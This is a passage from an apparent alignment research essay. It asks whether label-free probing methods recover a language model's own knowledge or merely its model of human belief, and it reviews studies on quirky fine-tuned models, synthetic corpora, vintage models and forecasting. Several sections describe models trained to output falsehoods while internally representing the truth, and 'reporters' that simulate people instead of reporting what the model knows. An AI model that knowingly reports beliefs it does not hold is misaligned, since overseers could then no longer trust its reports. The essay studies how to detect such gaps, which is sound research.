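where G is the set of scores on maths, X is an equal mixture of maths and political scores, and Var is the variance. If a method gives maths claims scores of 4 or −4 and political claims 1 or −1, the result is 94%. If it gives both kinds 4 or −4, the result is 50%. Every method that lacked correct labels scored below 60%, even though some ranked the maths solutions well, so their confidence on unanswerable claims was comparable to their confidence on maths.

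This seems to be evidence against the "don't know" test that Burns proposed, but the political claims are a poor example of questions on which people have no view. Most people have firm opinions about gun laws, so a feature that represents some group's beliefs should give confident scores to claims about those laws. The measure also falls when a method gives one kind of claim higher scores than the other, as contrast-consistent search did.

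### Why one or two model sizes cannot show a trend

The distraction tests ran on the smaller model and the political claims on the larger one, so no test in this part of the study shows how results change with model size. Running the same test on two sizes of model would not be enough to show the shape of the trend. Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful on their questions about misconceptions. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) reports that a follow-up by Jason Wei and others found a U-shaped curve, with truthfulness rising again beyond a certain size. Two models could therefore show truthfulness falling or rising with size, depending on which part of the curve they came from.

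A study that could show a trend would need five parts.

1. A family of at least six models of rising size that learned from the same text. The Pythia models, which researchers built for comparisons of this kind, are an example, although the largest has only 12 billion parameters and a new family would have to go much further. The horizontal axis of the plot should be capability on a separate test, because two models of equal size can differ in what they know.
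2. The same questions for every model, in the three classes used earlier: people know the answer, people are confidently wrong, and people have no view. Surveys of the public and of specialists would record both groups' answers in advance. Half the statements should be true. A list of popular myths contains only false statements, and Canavan and colleagues found that an unbalanced set can change the results of label-free probes.
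3. A check of which answers each model knows, using a probe trained on other questions and predictions that depend on the answer.
4. Several measures of salience, each applied to truth and to human belief.
5. The margin between the two on disputed questions, averaged per question and plotted against capability.

The third part matters because a label-free method can improve simply because the model knows more. For example, if a small model knows the truth on 20 of 100 disputed questions and a large one on 80, and the method returns the truth on 15 and 60 of them respectively, its score quadruples. But it still finds three quarters of what each model knows, and the dispute is about whether that fraction changes.

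The study also needs many disputed questions. If the margin has a standard deviation of 1 nat across questions, researchers need about 200 questions per model for a difference of 0.2 nats between two models to be twice its standard error. The loss in contrast-consistent search doesn't distinguish a sharp truth feature from a sharp feature for human belief, so for that method researchers would instead count how many random starting points lead to each.

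### Why the study needs several measures

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* gives a reason to use more than one measure. The study split truth-seeking into seven failures to avoid, such as parroting common wisdom, confirmation bias and inconsistent beliefs, and found promising ways to measure six. It then trained models on one measure and tested them on others. About half the time, the training didn't help or made the other measure worse. Only two pairs showed significant transfer, and in both the training and the test used the same kind of question. Across system prompts, accuracy at forecasting did not correlate with accuracy at judging academic papers. The paper presents this work as preliminary, but the results suggest that a gain on one measure is weak evidence of gains on the others.

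Its results on mutual predictability matter most here, because internal coherence maximization relies on the same quantity. Models whose answers were easier to predict from one another tended to have higher ratings on LMArena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. This correlation grew with the size of the judge (the model doing the predicting) when the judge had only been pretrained, but shrank with size when the judge had also been trained to follow instructions. Judges trained to reason fell in between. Testing only one kind of model could therefore give the wrong direction for a trend, so the proposed study should repeat its measurements after training on human ratings and again after training on outcomes. Because the LMArena ratings come from people's votes, a correlation with them can't show that a measure tracks truth where people are wrong.

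The two sides of the dispute make different predictions about such a study.

| Measurement | If own knowledge becomes more salient | If human belief stays at least as salient |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of truth over popular belief | Rises with capability and becomes positive | Stays negative, or falls |
| Margin of truth over specialists' belief | Becomes positive once the model is more accurate than specialists | Stays at or below zero, even where a labeled probe finds the truth |
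| Questions on which people have no view | Label-free answers are firm and better than chance | They are undecided, or match an imagined specialist |
| Effect of training on outcomes | Margin also rises on unrelated questions | Outputs improve but the margin does not |
| Result that would refute this view | The margin over specialists' belief stays negative and flat while the model's accuracy on those questions climbs past theirs | The margin over specialists' belief is positive and growing on most measures, on answers the model can't have read |

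A positive margin over popular belief would not refute the view that the model of human belief becomes more salient, because a feature for specialists' opinion would also produce that margin. The measures might also disagree, or the margin might be positive in chemistry and negative in history. Such results would support the Alignment Research Center's prediction of mixed reporters, which translate some of the model's knowledge and simulate people for the rest.

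It is hard to find disputed questions whose answers researchers know but the model has not read. Researchers can teach a model to give wrong answers, write a training corpus with errors in it, withhold everything published after some date, or ask about events that haven't happened yet.

### Models taught to answer as an ill-informed character

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a wrong rule when it mentioned Bob. In arithmetic, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and in geography he treats a region's largest city as its capital.

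The researchers trained probes on easy questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. For each probe, they measured how much it closed the gap between reporting Bob's answers and reporting the truth as well as the model allowed.

| Probe | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Trained on correct labels for statement pairs | 75% |
| Contrast-consistent search on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
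| Contrast-consistent search on all questions | 15% |
| Top principal component on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Top principal component on all questions | 36% |

A model can keep a readable representation of the truth while its output is false. This was clearest in the middle layers, and probes on later layers sometimes followed the output instead. The share of the gap that probes recovered also rose with the capability of the base model, which is some of the only evidence on the trend in dispute. But label-free methods did much worse when Mallen and colleagues trained them on hard questions without answers, the kind they are supposed to work on. They were also sensitive to wording. On one model, contrast-consistent search recovered 67% of the gap with a single question format, nothing when the formats varied, and 52% when the formats varied but every question ended by asking whether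 the statement was factually correct.

The main confound is that Bob's answers don't resemble human belief. His rules are simple, no group of people follows them, and the model met them only in a short round of fine-tuning, whereas it learned human belief from almost all of its pretraining text. The same fine-tuning rewarded correct answers for Alice, which may have made truth easier to find. Since people know all the answers, "truth" here could be what an informed person would say. The experiment can show that a model still represents the truth after learning to say something false, and that a method can recover it, but not whether a superhuman model's knowledge would be more salient than a model of human belief learned in pretraining. Replacing Bob's rules with real survey answers, including myths, would bring the test closer to the question.

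*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, while other recent work trains separate decoders to put activations into words. Either method could be added to the list of measures. Both are reporters like the one in the SmartVault example, though, so they could learn to report what a person would conclude.

### Corpora whose authors are wrong by design

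Building the training text from scratch removes the problem with Bob, because the errors are then part of pretraining. Joshi and colleagues invented arithmetic operators that each had a true and a false meaning, so the symbol for addition might also stand for subtraction. Some fictional authors usually used the true meanings, and others usually used the false ones. After a small network had learned from their equations, probes could read both answers from its activations before it wrote a result. Whichever author was writing, the probes were 92 to 100% accurate for the true answer and 79 to 96% accurate for the false one.

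The network treated truth as a general trait only if the same authors were truthful about most operators. When each author was right about a different subset, the network predicted that the most truthful test author would be wrong about an operator it had not yet seen that author use. The most similar of the other authors had been wrong about that operator. This supports the idea that a model learns truth as the habit of a kind of author. The paper defines text as truthful if it agrees with what most domain experts accept, so its evidence from real language models can't separate truth from expert belief.

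Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, asked when a model prefers correct answers at all. He trained models on maths problems that came with right and wrong solutions equally often, and measured

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

where the sum covers every wrong solution his generator could have produced. A model that merely copies the frequencies in the text scores 50%. The table gives the share for two of his model sizes, one of them the largest, in a test on new problems.

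| Wrong solutions in the training text | 418 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| A random error each time | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| One false rule, applied consistently | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| An error that a digit in the problem determines | 44.7% | 43.7% |

The models had a modest preference for truth over random errors and none over a consistent false rule, and making the models seven times larger changed neither result. One set of models preferred the truth over a single false rule, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The last row may reflect a shift towards the errors or just less confidence in the right answer. In another experiment, when the false rule supplied 80% of the solutions, the model preferred it to the truth in 90% of comparisons. The errors were also random in the corpus that Ravfogel and colleagues used to show how a truth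 direction emerges. A popular myth is more like the consistent rule, because the people who believe it all make the same mistake.

Krestnikov also warns that comparing the right answer with one wrong answer at a time can be misleading. If the right answer makes up half of the training data and ten equally common wrong answers make up the rest, a model that copies frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. The right answer then wins every comparison, although the model has no preference for truth. The first version of his single-author preprint relied on such comparisons, and he has since withdrawn three of its claims. Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem because they have only one wrong answer.

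The main confound in these corpora is that the designer decides how the truth is connected to everything else. In Krestnikov's corpus, a wrong solution contradicts only the right one. In the real world, the claim that we use only ten percent of our brains conflicts with brain scans, reports of injuries and much else. An invented corpus can show under which conditions truth becomes easier to find than a shared error, but not which conditions hold in the text that superhuman models learn from. A more useful corpus would contain registers, ledgers and headstone inscriptions that depend on hidden facts, along with documents that repeat a myth about those facts. Researchers could then vary the share of documents that record observations and see at what point a label-free method switches from finding the myth to finding the facts.

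### Models that stop at a date

Real text can also serve, if it ends before people learned the answer. Researchers call models that learn only from such text vintage models.

| Model | Parameters | Text ends | Tokens of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 260 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Several dates, 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion |
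| GPT-1905 | 3.29 billion | Just before 1905 | About 40 billion |

Researchers could test these models on all three classes of question as they stood at the time. The training text of a 1930 model includes the claims that the Earth orbits the Sun, which people knew, and that the continents don't move, which most geologists then believed. It also covers static electricity, but not the process of copying a printed page with charged plates and powder, which Chester Carlson patented in 1942. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, propose testing their model on later inventions like Carlson's. So far they have measured the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The surprise rises after 1930, most strongly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off.

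Such models also let researchers vary the cutoff date while keeping the size fixed. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several such series, including yearly models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. Suppose researchers had a model for every year from 1980 to 2000 and used a label-free method to get each one's answer to whether stress causes most stomach ulcers. Marshall and Warren published their evidence for a bacterium in the early 1980s, but an American consensus panel recommended antibiotics only in 1994. If the answer changed in the mid-1980s, the method would be following the evidence, or at least the few authors who had understood it, whereas a change in the mid-1990s would mean it was following medical opinion. To rule out that the method was following those few authors, researchers would need questions on which nobody had yet drawn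 the right conclusion.

The main confound is leakage of later facts into the training data. An earlier version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, because documents with wrong dates or modern footnotes got past the filters. Modern software for reading scanned pages can also insert modern facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of 2,344 events to check whether its model, TypewriterLM, keeps to its cutoff. Later training can also bring in modern knowledge. A current Claude model judged talkie's replies during its later training, so a salience test should use the version from before that stage. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a model of pre-1900 text, was trained further on observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain,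 such as radioactive decay. That choice of problems already signals that the textbooks in its training data are wrong. Comparing two models without this later training, one with a cutoff before a discovery and one with a cutoff after it, avoids the problem. *GPT-1905*, for example, was trained on Max Planck's early work but on nothing about the photon.

Hindsight can also distort the choice of questions, because famous reversals come to mind easily. If the list contained only reversals, a model that rejected every expert opinion would get a perfect score. The list should include equally many cases in which the experts of 1930 held a contested view and turned out to be right.

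Vintage models are the best existing way to test real human belief against facts that came later, but they are far from superhuman. Levine and colleagues gave them a few example programs and asked them to write new ones. The models improved slowly with training compute, but every correct answer was a one-line program or a small change to an example. In the most impressive one, the model changed a plus to a minus to turn a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it. In April 2026 the team was training a model at the level of GPT-3 and estimated that enough text survives to train one like the original ChatGPT. If such a model returns popular belief, it may be because it lacks the knowledge to give a better answer. The team has trained pairs of vintage and modern models at several sizes, so it could at least check whether the margin rises with capability within that range.

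### Forecasts against the crowd

In forecasting, the answer doesn't exist yet, so no document can leak it, and the market price provides a record of human belief to compare with the outcome. Researchers could pair the statements "it will happen" and "it will not", apply a label-free method to an up-to-date model, and obtain a probability r. They would then ask whether r improves on the price:

combined forecast = price + w · (r − price)

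Researchers would use old questions to fit w, the weight on the method's forecast r, and then test the combined forecast on new questions. If the market price is 0.80, r is 0.40 and w is 0.25, the combined forecast is 0.70. If w is zero, r adds nothing useful to the crowd's forecast. If w is reliably positive, the method has found something other than the crowd's belief.

Researchers should choose the questions before the outcomes are known, because scoring only the events that the crowd got wrong rewards any forecaster who disagrees with it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated crowd gives 1,000 events an 80% chance each. About 200 won't happen, and on those, a forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, while the crowd gets 0.64 (lower is better). Over all 1,000 events, the crowd does better, scoring 0.16 to the forecaster's 0.25.

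The main confound is that what the method reads from a model may come from the crowd. Leaving the price out of the prompt helps, but news articles often quote odds, polls and experts. A positive w could also mean that the method found the opinion of specialists who don't bet. A w of zero is also hard to interpret at present, because models often forecast less accurately than the traders. In *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, the human crowd had a Brier score of 0.15 (lower is better), while models that differed about a hundredfold in size scored between 0.20 and 0.27. Even a perfect reading of such a model's own knowledge could add nothing to the information in the price.

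If models became clearly better forecasters than the crowd without seeing its odds, forecasting would be the one test here in which neither the researchers nor the people who wrote the training text knew the answer when the method gave it. It would still cover only events that happen soon and that people can recognize afterwards. Events may never show whether a model is right about why a government fell or about the safety of the model's own plans.
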